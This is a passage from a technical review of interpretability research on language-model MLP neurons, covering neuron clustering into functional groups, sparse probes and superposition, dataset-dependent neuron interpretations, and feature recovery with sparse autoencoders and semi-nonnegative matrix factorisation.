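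With a stricter threshold of 0.3, about 95 percent of clusters contained neurons from a single layer or neighbouring layers. The residual stream probably explains part of this, because it carries each dimension of one layer's output into the same dimension of the next.

Dalvi and colleagues also report, based on their probe-based ranking and not the clusters, that at least 92 percent of neurons can be removed for any one task. To keep at least 97 percent of the full classifier's performance in BERT, they needed 290 neurons for tagging parts of speech and 750 for dividing sentences into phrases, but only 10 for deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They had first trained BERT further on each sentence-level task, including the question comparison, which may have concentrated the relevant information in fewer neurons.

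### Dividing an MLP layer into experts

In a *mixture of experts*, a transformer layer has several smaller MLPs, called *experts*, instead of one large one, and sends each word to only one or a few of them. In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) asked whether the MLP neurons of an ordinary transformer already form groups like these experts. In T5-Large, a transformer that turns one text into another, 90 percent of inputs activate less than 5 percent of the MLP neurons.

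They grouped the neurons in two ways. One clusters the key vectors $k_i$, since neurons with similar keys respond to similar inputs. The other measures how strongly two neurons are active together,

$$\text{co-activation}(n, m) = \sum_{x \,:\, a_n(x) > 0,\; a_m(x) > 0} a_n(x)\, a_m(x)$$

and divides the layer so that neurons with high co-activation stay together. If two neurons have activations of 2, 0 and 1 and of 3, 1 and 0 on three inputs, only the first input counts, and their co-activation is 6. Both methods produce groups of equal size, here 32 neurons.

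For each input, the researchers then used only the groups that a small trained network predicted would be most active, which together contained 20 percent of the neurons. On a reading comprehension test, the full model scored 81.3 percent. It scored 79.0 percent with the co-activation groups and 75.0 percent with random groups.

Grouping neurons by joint activity clearly helps, but part of the success comes from the small number of active neurons. Selecting groups by their actual activity instead of a prediction gave random groups a score of 80.0, almost as high as the 80.8 for groups based on joint activity. The joint-activity groups make it easier to predict which neurons an input needs, but this is only limited evidence that each group has its own function.

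### Testing whether the groups have functions

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested for functions directly. They collected 576 yes-or-no classification problems: 529 on telling apart two senses of a word, 39 on recognising whether a statement of fact is correct, and 8 on language tasks such as judging sentiment.

To score an MLP neuron on a problem, they take its highest activation in each sentence and sort the sentences by that value. They calculate the *average precision*, which is high when the sentences whose answer is "yes" are near the top. If the "yes" sentences are first and third, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, for an average of 0.83. They also score the reverse order, in case the neuron responds to "no", and keep the higher value. A score of 0.5 means the neuron is useless for the problem, and 1 means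 it separates the sentences perfectly.

For each problem, the top 1 percent of neurons in a layer were marked. Problems of the same kind shared more of these neurons than problems of different kinds, though some neurons were useful for both facts and tasks. In networks with random weights, the overlap was about 1 percent, as expected by chance.

The researchers then used MoEfication to divide each MLP layer of T5 into 16 experts without changing the model's weights or outputs. They also studied Switch Transformer, which was built with separate experts. They called an expert *functional* if it contained significantly more top neurons for one kind of problem than expected from a random distribution (p < 0.001). The table shows the share of functional experts, with random groups of the same size for comparison.

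| Kind of problem | T5, random groups | T5, experts | Switch Transformer, random groups | Switch Transformer, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 25.2% | 33.8% | 22.6% | 35.4% |
| Facts | 6.1% | 21.4% | 5.2% | 26.0% |
| Tasks | 0.7% | 12.0% | 0.3% | 21.9% |

The significance test assumes the problems are independent, but the same neuron often ranks high on many of them. A random group that includes a few such neurons can therefore pass the test, so the comparison with random groups matters more than the p-value. That comparison gives strong evidence of specialised experts for tasks and facts, but fairly weak evidence of them for word senses.

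Zhang and colleagues tested whether T5 uses these experts by adding random noise to their activations in the last four layers, now divided into 96 experts each. They ranked the experts by their scores on four tasks. Disturbing the top 10 percent, about 3 percent of all the experts in the model, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30 percent, to about the level of guessing. When they disturbed more than 6 percent, disturbing whole experts lowered accuracy more than disturbing the same number of top-ranked single neurons. This was also true on five tasks not used for the ranking.

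Zhang and colleagues conclude that the neurons in an expert cooperate, but the neurons may instead be redundant, like the short-range number units in the LSTM. The researchers measured only language tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that an expert affects only its own function. To show that, they would have to disturb the experts for facts, for example, and check that performance drops on knowledge tasks but not on sentiment analysis.

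In Switch Transformer, they restricted the model to either its functional experts or an equal number of other experts, then trained it briefly on each of seven tasks. Average accuracy was 74.45 percent with the functional experts, 72.78 percent with the others and 73.23 percent with no restriction. The functional experts did better than the others on all seven tasks, though by less than 0.2 points on two of them.

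### How the groups develop during training

Zhang and colleagues also trained both models from scratch and saved a copy every 5,000 steps. For each copy, they ranked the experts by their average score on a problem and measured the correlation with the previous copy's ranking. They did the same for single neurons. The expert rankings reached a correlation of 0.9 after about 15 percent of training, whereas the neuron rankings stabilised only after about 75 percent. They conclude that a transformer first develops a coarse modular structure and then the functions of individual neurons.

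Part of this difference may be due to averaging. If the scores of 100 neurons fluctuate independently, their average fluctuates only a tenth as much, so the ranking of the groups would settle first even if the groups were meaningless. Random groups settled more slowly than the experts, which shows that averaging does not explain the whole difference. But random groups also have nearly equal averages, so small fluctuations can easily change their order.

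For T5, the researchers took the experts from the finished model and traced the same sets of neurons back through training. These sets had stable scores early on, but clustering the early model might not have found them.

Some individual neurons also stabilize early in training. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) looked for MLP neurons with close counterparts in other copies of GPT-2 small after 25, 50 and 75 percent of training. The share of neurons with such counterparts rose only from 4.74 to 5.71 percent. More than 80 percent of those found at one point still had counterparts at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90 percent did.

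Nandan and colleagues report that zeroing these neurons changed the model's predictions considerably, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. The second result is hard to believe, since the others make up about 95 percent of the MLP neurons, but the figures on persistence don't depend on that result.

### Using the groups in fine-tuning

Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023), in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, used such groups to improve *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model on a particular task. Their method, EMoE, clusters the neurons of one or two MLP layers by their key vectors, usually into 64 experts. For each input $h$, it compares $h$ with the average key of every expert. Since

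$$h \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h \cdot k_i$$

the result is the average dot product of the expert's $n$ neurons, and a high value suggests that many of them will be active. EMoE uses only the top quarter or half of the experts and adds no trainable weights.

The gains were small but fairly consistent. Average scores on a set of language tasks rose from 84.35 to 85.09 for BERT-Large, and accuracy on a broad knowledge test rose from 56.18 to 57.11 percent for Llama-30B. Different tasks used different experts, though one expert was active on all eight tasks. Another was very active on two tasks and barely active on two others.

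Qiu and colleagues found that they could merge the experts back into an ordinary layer after fine-tuning and keep almost all of the gain. Splitting the layer only after fine-tuning brought no improvement on average. The benefit therefore comes from switching off part of the layer during training, and they attribute it to blocking neurons that would interfere with the new task. But switching off parts of a network during training can also improve results for more general reasons, so a higher score is only indirect evidence that the groups have distinct functions.

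### Who decides how many groups there are

None of these methods shows how many groups a model has. MoEfication uses groups of 32 neurons to balance speed and accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used 16 experts per layer to match Switch Transformer, then 96 for finer control. Dalvi and colleagues set a distance threshold instead of a number of groups, but judged the thresholds by accuracy on labelled tasks.

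Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, group the MLP neurons of all layers together, and sort the input texts at the same time. Each of $K$ modules consists of a set of neurons $U_k$ and a set of texts $S_k$. If $A_{us}$ is the standardised activation of neuron $u$ on text $s$, the method looks for the division that maximises

$$\frac{\sum_k \sum_{u \in U_k,\, s \in S_k} A_{us}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|} \times \frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

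The first factor is the average activation inside the modules, so it is high when neurons are in the same module as the texts that activate them. The second is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, which is low when any module is very small. Two modules of size 100 have a harmonic mean of 100, while sizes of 190 and 10 give 19. The program starts from an ordinary clustering. It moves each neuron to the module where it raises the overall score most, does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

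Yu and colleagues tried 5, 10, 15 and 20 modules in three Qwen2.5 models. With 15 modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, a classifier given only each module's average activation on a text identified the kind of text with 82.4 percent accuracy. The accuracy was 79.1 percent with modules from k-means, a standard clustering method. The modules contain information about topics, but these tests don't show whether the model depends on them.

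With 10 modules, the researchers found one for algorithmic programming. With 20, they found separate ones for debugging and for software and system programming, which they take as a sign of a hierarchy. They may be right, but the program always returns $K$ modules, with $K$ set in advance. It also favors modules of equal size, which makes it hard to discover that one function needs far more neurons than another.

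*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more systematic way to judge a clustering, though it groups the units of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. One of its measures is the gap statistic, which compares how compact the clusters are with how compact they would be in data without structure. Another is a language model's rating of how well a description fits each group. This rating favours groups that are easy to describe, so human concepts again influence the choice of clustering.

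### Where the names come from

Clustering neurons does not show what each cluster does. Zhang and colleagues needed 576 labelled datasets to identify what their experts do, and used three broad categories of function chosen in advance. They acknowledge that these categories overlap and may not suit transformers. Yu and colleagues gave a language model the texts that activated each module most and used its summaries as names. They report that every module had a function people could recognise, but a language model can summarise almost any set of texts, so the names need to be tested on new texts.

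Even so, Shafran and colleagues' objection does not fit these methods well. Correlation clustering and Yu and colleagues' method both group neurons by their joint activity, without using concept labels to form the groups. Their main weakness is that they put every neuron in exactly one group. Yu and colleagues describe this as a simplification, and it means that their "decoupled" modules are separate partly by assumption.

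Grouping neurons by correlation can go wrong when a neuron has two roles. Suppose neuron T tracks tense, neuron P tracks plural number, and neuron M tracks the sum of the two. If tense and number are independent and vary equally, M has a correlation of about 0.71 with both T and P, so its distance from each is about 0.29. T and P are uncorrelated, so the distance between them is 1.

With a threshold of 0.3, correlation clustering arbitrarily puts M with either T or P. If M joins T, their average distance from P is (0.29 + 1)/2, or about 0.65, so P stays on its own and the group for plural number is missing a neuron. With a threshold of 0.7, the value used for the 85 percent figure, all three merge. Keeping one of them at random could then leave only T and lose plural number altogether. No threshold produces the overlapping groups {T, M} and {P, M}. That would require a method that lets one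 neuron belong to several groups, such as matrix factorisation.

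## Sparse probes and neurons that respond to several concepts

A neuron that tracks both tense and plural number can mislead anyone searching for the best single neuron for tense, because it may do well in a test on verbs that won't reveal its other role. Gurnee and colleagues studied this problem in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* by limiting how many neurons a probe could use.

### Probes limited to k neurons

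A *k-sparse probe* is a linear classifier that gives nonzero weight to at most $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, it is a threshold on one neuron's activation.

Gurnee and colleagues trained such probes on the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The smallest model has 12,288 of these neurons and the largest has 524,288. They tested over 100 concepts in ten categories, including parts of speech, programming languages and people's occupations.

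To choose the $k$ neurons, they first narrowed each layer to the 1,024 neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with the concept and examples without it. They then compared several methods of choosing among these, and trained a new probe on the chosen neurons each time. The simplest method takes the $k$ neurons with the largest differences. Another trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, and repeats this with fewer and fewer neurons. The method that needs the most computation searches for a set that is provably the best for the training data.

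The table shows average F1 scores on new examples. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that have the concept) and recall (the share of examples with the concept that the probe flags).

| Choice of neurons | F1 with one neuron | F1 with eight neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Largest difference in averages | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
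| Largest weights with an L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Provably best set | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The simplest method does almost as well as the others. The provably best set of neurons is still useful as an answer to Antverg and Belinkov, who had shown that a probe can perform well even when the neuron ranking is bad. But the set is guaranteed to be the best only among the 50 neurons left after an even stricter filter, and the search often reached its one-minute time limit before finishing. The filter also scores neurons one at a time, so it can discard a neuron that is useful only in combination with others.

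A high score at $k = 1$ means that one neuron separates the examples in the test data. If the score rises only as $k$ grows, the probe needs several neurons, which can happen for different reasons. A model might detect athletes with separate neurons for baseball players, footballers and so on. It might also represent "living female footballer" with one neuron for being alive, one for gender and one for football. Gurnee and colleagues call both cases *composition*, and neither requires any single neuron to be polysemantic.

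Checking whether only one of the neurons is active for each athlete can identify the first kind of composition. It can't distinguish the second kind from superposition, because all three neurons are active together in both.

Some concepts need far more neurons. The probes needed about 1,024 to distinguish true from false statements with 90 percent accuracy in the best layer. The researchers suspect that these probes detected the model's response to an unexpected word rather than falsehood itself.

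### How five features fit into two dimensions

Superposition lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues give an idealised construction that shows how this can work. It places the directions $w_1, \dots, w_n$ of $n$ features at equal distances around a circle. If feature $i$ is present, the network stores the two numbers in $w_i$. To read feature $j$ from the stored vector $h$, it computes

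$$\hat{x}_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot h + b)$$

For five features, the squared length of each $w_j$ has to be 1.447 and the bias $b$ −0.447. If only feature 1 is present, the dot product is 1.447 for feature 1, 0.447 for its two neighbours and −1.171 for the other two. Adding the bias and applying ReLU gives exactly 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the rest.

If two features occur together, the network stores the sum of their vectors, and the result can be badly wrong:

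| Feature read | Only feature 1 present | Features 1 and 3 present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.447 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

In the second case, the network misses both features and falsely detects another. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely or never occur together. Two-word phrases are an extreme example, because only one pair of words can end at any given position in a text.

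### Early layers: one neuron for many phrases

Gurnee and colleagues looked for this in 21 compound terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For each term, they collected 2,000 passages ending in it and 8,000 ending in a pair that shared only one of its words, such as "social" followed by a different word. They found many single neurons that separated the two kinds of passage almost perfectly.

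On ordinary text, the same neurons each responded to a large variety of unrelated phrases. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model, for example, responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Looking at the strongest activations would not have revealed this variety, because 16 of this neuron's top 20 examples in a sample of 10 billion tokens were German words starting with "Schönhe".

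Several such neurons together can still identify a phrase. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Text | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated phrase 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Unrelated phrase 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Unrelated phrase 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

A threshold of 5 on the sum of the neurons' activations picks out "social security", which no threshold on a single neuron can do. The researchers also found three real neurons in one layer whose summed activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from all other word combinations they observed.

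Searching for a single neuron gives a misleading result here if the test data contain only "social security" and near misses such as "social media". Neuron A also responds to unrelated phrases, but the data include none, so it gets an excellent score and looks like a neuron for "social security".

Polysemantic neurons alone don't prove superposition, which requires a model to represent more features than it has neurons, and 21 terms are far too few to show that. Gurnee and colleagues instead argue that GPT-3, which has 5 million neurons, probably encodes information about more people than that, and people are only one kind of thing it represents.

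They also looked for traces of superposition in the weights. In the circle construction, fitting in more features requires larger weights and more negative biases. Ten features, for example, need a squared length of 5.24 and a bias of −4.24. In all seven models, this pattern was much stronger in roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers than in the rest. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the construction has as many ReLU neurons as features and compresses the features only in the two stored numbers. The researchers expect the same pattern when there are fewer neurons than features, but acknowledge that something else could cause it.

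### Middle layers: neurons for a language or a kind of text

Gurnee and colleagues expected broad properties of a text, such as being in French or in Python, to have dedicated neurons. Such properties affect the prediction of almost every word, so interference would make many predictions worse. The probes found neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that were active almost exclusively in one language, programming language or type of document. Neuron 3108 in layer 6 of the 1-billion-parameter model responds to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

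The researchers also set some of these neurons to zero and measured the model's loss, which rises as its next-word predictions get worse. Setting one neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8 percent on average in the smallest model, but by only 0.2 percent in the largest. The loss on text in other contexts barely changed.

The selectivity is good evidence that the models use these neurons for the contexts the probes identified. The effect is 40 times smaller in the largest model, but this difference is harder to interpret because that model also has 43 times as many neurons, so each one may matter less. Ablating neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, had very little effect on the model's answers, so ablation did not confirm that the model uses them. Other neurons may carry the same information, or the model may have computed the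 fact earlier.

### What changes with model size

To test the effect of model size, Gurnee and colleagues reduced $k$ from 256 to 1 in all seven models. On average, larger models represented concepts with fewer neurons. This trend was clear for programming languages and facts about people, but model size made little difference for parts of speech and compound terms. Some of the simplest properties of the text needed fewer neurons in the smallest models.

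The researchers suggest that increasing a model's size has two opposing effects. A larger model can learn rarer concepts and give them their own neurons, but it can also split a broad concept into several narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and words capitalized for emphasis online. A probe for capital letters then needs more neurons in the larger model, even though each neuron is more specific.

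### The same neuron on different datasets

Gurnee and colleagues warn that a high probe score does not prove that a neuron is dedicated to one concept. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and most of the rest were on section headings.

A probe's test data can easily miss rare concepts that also activate a neuron. Suppose a neuron fires on all 1,000 title words in a million-word corpus and also on 1,200 words in headings. Its true precision as a detector of title words is 1,000/2,200, or 45 percent. But if the test compares the title words with 1,000 random other words, only about one of those will come from a heading, and the precision will appear to be 99.9 percent.

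Even the French neuron responds to French names in texts in other languages. A neuron that looked specific to ice hockey turned out to respond to Canadian topics more generally. To show that a neuron has only one meaning, researchers would have to define the concept exactly and search billions of words for exceptions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore think a firm conclusion isn't possible for now.

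Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, had already shown how much the concept a neuron seems to respond to depends on the dataset. They treated as neurons the 768 output dimensions of BERT's final layer, at a marker that stands for the whole sentence. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they were about people taking objects out of pockets or bags.

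The researchers collected the ten most activating sentences for 25 neurons and 33 random directions, drawing each set from one of four datasets, and mixed these sets with sets of ten random sentences. Two people looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether it was random. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, 82 percent of those for random directions and 14 percent of the random sets. Across the four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

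BERT gives similar vectors to sentences that are similar or come from the same dataset. The ten sentences furthest in any direction are therefore often close together, and a reader will find something they share even if the direction has no overall meaning. This explains why random directions looked as meaningful as neurons.

Some meanings did hold across datasets. For 1.9 percent of pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in all four datasets. This is far more than chance would produce, but much less than the 23 to 30 percent found within a single dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

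The comparison with random directions may give a different result for MLP neurons, where there is more reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful. In the early layers of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, Gurnee and colleagues found that the best 50 neurons predicted compound terms better than the best 50 random mixtures of neurons. But the neurons they studied still had different meanings in ordinary text.

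### Separate activation ranges for separate concepts

A neuron might respond to different concepts at different levels of activation. La Rosa and colleagues found this in image models, and Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) later investigated it in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They treat output dimensions near the top of the model as neurons, and categories of text, such as sports or business news, as concepts.

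One study ranked neurons by average absolute activation and took the top 30 percent for each category. In GPT-2, the sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60 percent. The study concluded that even highly salient neurons are polysemantic. This uses the word loosely, since positive and negative reviews are related concepts. Ranking by activation also favours neurons that are strongly active on any text, which would by itself produce a large overlap.

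Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Haider and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lecomte and colleagues, which found that a network's starting weights could produce such neurons even when the network had enough room for every feature.

Within one category, a neuron's activations roughly followed a bell curve. Haider and colleagues therefore assigned each category the range

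$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\; \mu + 2.5\sigma]$$

where $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation on that category and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. About 99 percent of a bell curve lies in this range. If a neuron has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.4 on sports news, the range runs from 1 to 3. To remove sports, the researchers set the neuron to zero only when its activation falls between those values. An activation of 4 on business news stays as it is.

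They compared this with zeroing the same neurons on every input. They intervened on 50 percent of the neurons in BERT and GPT-2 and 30 percent in Llama. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the category they tried to remove and for the other categories.

| Model and texts | Always zeroed: target | Always zeroed: others | Zeroed in range: target | Zeroed in range: others |
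|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news | −27.1 | +1.2 | −26.1 | +1.3 |
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia entries | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia entries | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 |

Always zeroing the neurons for a news category raised Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.0 to 12.8, while using ranges raised it only to 8.0.

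Unsurprisingly, ranges did better. They cover almost all activations on the target category, so the two interventions are nearly identical on that category. On other texts, the range method changes only some of the activations that the other method changes. The size of the remaining damage is more informative, and it depends on how well the ranges separate the categories. The separation is fairly good in GPT-2 and poor in Llama, where removing one category of encyclopedia entry still lowered performance on the others by 66 points.

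Direct measurements of overlap also show that the claim that concepts occupy distinct ranges holds much better for some models and categories than for others. For encyclopedia entries in BERT, 86 percent of the comparisons between two categories in one neuron showed an overlap below a quarter. For texts expressing emotions in Llama, only 4 percent of the comparisons showed an overlap that low, and 42 percent showed an overlap above three quarters.

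### Giving one neuron several descriptions

Other researchers still study whole neurons but give each one several descriptions. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) sample 1,000 texts from the top 1 percent of a neuron's activations. They group these texts into five clusters by similarity, which a separate model measures, and a language model then labels each cluster. The labels for one MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, which an earlier study had called possibly monosemantic, included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

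They test the labels as *CoSy* does, but with generated texts instead of images. The score is the AUC, where 0.5 is chance level.

| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best of PRISM's five | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Average of PRISM's five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| One description from an earlier method | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The best of five descriptions has an advantage over a single one. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of five descriptions taken from other neurons still scored 0.65. The gap between that and the 0.85 for the neurons' own descriptions shows that at least one of the five usually fits well. But the five score no better on average than a single description, so there is little evidence that a typical neuron has five meanings.

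The method also returns five clusters for every neuron. Several of them can be variants of one concept, as when a neuron responds to knives, forks and spoons. Gurnee and colleagues call such a neuron *faceted*, and note that the line between related and unrelated meanings is subjective. PRISM accounts for this by measuring how similar the five labels are.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of meanings vary. A language model first writes a broad description of the texts that activate a neuron most, then splits it into simple conditions, which the program groups by meaning. The model then rewrites each group's description over several rounds, using as feedback the correlation between the activations predicted from the description and the real ones.

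The method produced an average of 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Rewriting raised the scores by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama. The main comparison is with the same method without rewriting. Because both versions use the same groups, the comparison shows that feedback improves the wording but doesn't test whether the number of concepts is right.

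Both methods use only strong activations and describe each neuron separately. Even a complete list of the phrases that activate neurons A, B and C would not show that the sum of the neurons' activations identifies "social security".

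## Recovering features from the activations themselves

Researchers have to look at which neurons are active together to find a combination like the one for "social security" without knowing the phrase in advance. Clustering does this but puts every neuron in exactly one group, while sparse autoencoders and matrix factorisation allow a neuron to belong to many groups.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions from a long list. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of nonnegative numbers $f$, and its decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation of $x$:

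$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training brings $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature, and the matching entry of $f$ measures how strongly it is present. There are usually far more features than dimensions in $x$. The vectors in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, and published SAEs for them have about 16,000 or 65,000 features. Features are labeled after training, usually by a language model that describes the texts on which each feature is most active.

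Shafran and colleagues argue that SAE features often do no better than other units in causal tests. They also object that SAEs learn their directions from scratch, commonly from the residual stream, so a feature doesn't show which neurons produce it. They instead factor the activations of the MLP neurons directly.

### What the two factors mean

Suppose a researcher records the activations of all neurons in one MLP layer on $n$ tokens of text. This gives a matrix $A$ with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. *Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation* (SNMF) approximates it as a product of two smaller matrices:

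$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, and its entries are how much each neuron contributes to it. Each row of $Y$ records how strongly one feature is present at each token. Only $Y$ has to be nonnegative (hence "semi"); $Z$ can have negative entries because MLP activations can be negative in many models.

Take the three neurons that correlation clustering could not sort, one for tense (T), one for plural number (P) and one that tracks the sum of the two (M). On the words "was", "dogs" and "were", their activations might be

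$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\\1&1&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column of $Z$ is a feature containing neurons T and M. The first row of $Y$ shows that this feature is present in "was" and "were", so it represents past tense. The second column contains P and M and represents plural number. "Were" has both features, and neuron M belongs to both groups.

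The features (2, −1, 1) and (−1, 2, 1) also reproduce the matrix exactly, with coefficients of 2/3 and 1/3 for "was", 1/3 and 2/3 for "dogs", and 1 and 1 for "were". Both mix tense with number. Allowing at most two neurons per feature would rule them out but leave other solutions. The features found therefore depend on the constraints and the starting point as well as the activations.

A feature $z_i$ becomes a direction in the residual stream when the layer's output weights are applied to it. Since neuron $j$ adds its vector $v_j$ in proportion to its activation, the group as a whole adds

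$$f_i = \sum_j z_{i,j}\, v_j$$

Here, the tense feature would add $v_T + v_M$ to the running vector. A researcher can therefore see which neurons make up a feature and how it directly affects that vector.

An SAE has nearly the same form, since it also multiplies nonnegative coefficients by features of either sign. But an SAE enforces sparsity by limiting the number of features per token, while Shafran and colleagues limit the number of neurons per feature. An SAE also has an encoder that processes new text in one step, whereas SNMF fits $Y$ only for the tokens in the original matrix.

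Jay Alammar applied this kind of factorisation to MLP activations in 2020 for an interactive visualisation tool. In 2021, Yun and colleagues factored BERT's hidden states with a method that Barez and colleagues describe as close to SNMF, because it required only the coefficients to be nonnegative. Hidden states are sums over many layers, so their factors don't identify groups of MLP neurons. Yun and colleagues used the factors mainly for linguistic analysis, whereas Shafran and colleagues also tested whether their own features change the text the model generates.

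### Fitting the factors

The program starts with random numbers in both matrices and improves one while holding the other fixed. With $Y$ fixed, finding the best $Z$ is an ordinary least-squares problem with a direct solution:

$$Z \leftarrow A Y^\top (Y Y^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable. With $Z$ fixed, the program multiplies every entry of $Y$ by a factor that cannot be negative:

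$$Y \leftarrow Y \odot \sqrt{\frac{[Z^\top A]_+ + [Z^\top Z]_-\,Y}{[Z^\top A]_- + [Z^\top Z]_+\,Y}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ and $[\,\cdot\,]_-$ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts. When nothing is negative, the fraction compares how well a feature matches the real activations with how well it matches the current reconstruction. If these two values are 4 and 1, the reconstruction contains too little of the feature, and the feature's coefficient doubles. If they are equal, the coefficient stays the same.

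At each training step, the program also keeps only the largest 1 percent of entries in each column of $Z$, by absolute value, and sets the rest to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 14,336 MLP neurons per layer, this leaves about 143 neurons per feature. For GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, Shafran and colleagues kept 5 percent.

They report that using 1 percent of neurons worked best in Llama for both of their tests. This holds for steering, where the score in layer 23 was 0.45 with 1 percent and 0.34 with 10 percent. But for concept detection, 10 percent scored slightly higher in four of the six layers.

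### Do the features match their descriptions?

Shafran and colleagues extracted 100, 200, 300 or 400 features from several layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small. GPT-4o-mini then described what the tokens most strongly associated with each feature had in common. One Llama feature represented the word "resonate", and another represented putting something in place, as in "enacted curfews".

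They then generated five sentences that fitted the description and five on unrelated topics. They computed the cosine similarity between the feature and the neurons' activations at each token, kept the highest value in each sentence, and averaged over the sentences of each kind. The concept detection score is

$$S_{CD} = \log\frac{\bar{a}_{\text{fitting}}}{\bar{a}_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

More than 75 percent of the features scored above zero. This is a weak test, because a feature with no connection to its description would pass about half the time, and sentences on unrelated topics are easy to distinguish from fitting ones. The average scores in Llama are more informative, ranging from 0.48 in the last layer to 2.99 in the first. With natural logarithms, similarity was about 1.6 times as high on fitting sentences as on unrelated ones in the last layer, and about 20 times as high in the first.

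The features did about as well as those from public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and sometimes better. But the descriptions of the public SAE features came from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue, so the test compares descriptions as well as features. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that access to $Y$ may have helped them write better descriptions.

SNMF clearly beat SAEs with 100 features trained on the same small dataset. SAEs were difficult to train on so little text. The researchers trained 252 of them and compared 2,520 saved versions, but many features still never became active or were active too often. This is a good reason to prefer SNMF when there is little text, but it doesn't show which method is better when there is a lot.

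### Steering with a feature

To test whether a feature affects the output, Shafran and colleagues gave the model the prompt "I think that" and amplified the feature while the model continued the text. They generated eight texts at each of seven strengths in both the positive and negative directions, 112 in all. GPT-4o-mini rated each text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept and, separately, on fluency. A feature's score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at its best setting.

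With 100 features per layer, SNMF scored higher than the SAEs in every layer tested. It also often matched or beat *difference of means*, a method that uses labels. For each concept, that method subtracts the average activations for 72 sentences that don't express the concept from the average for 72 that do.

In absolute terms, steering did not work very well. These are the average scores of SNMF features in Llama, on the scale from 0 to 2:

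| Layer | 0 | 8 | 16 | 23 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept and fluency | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

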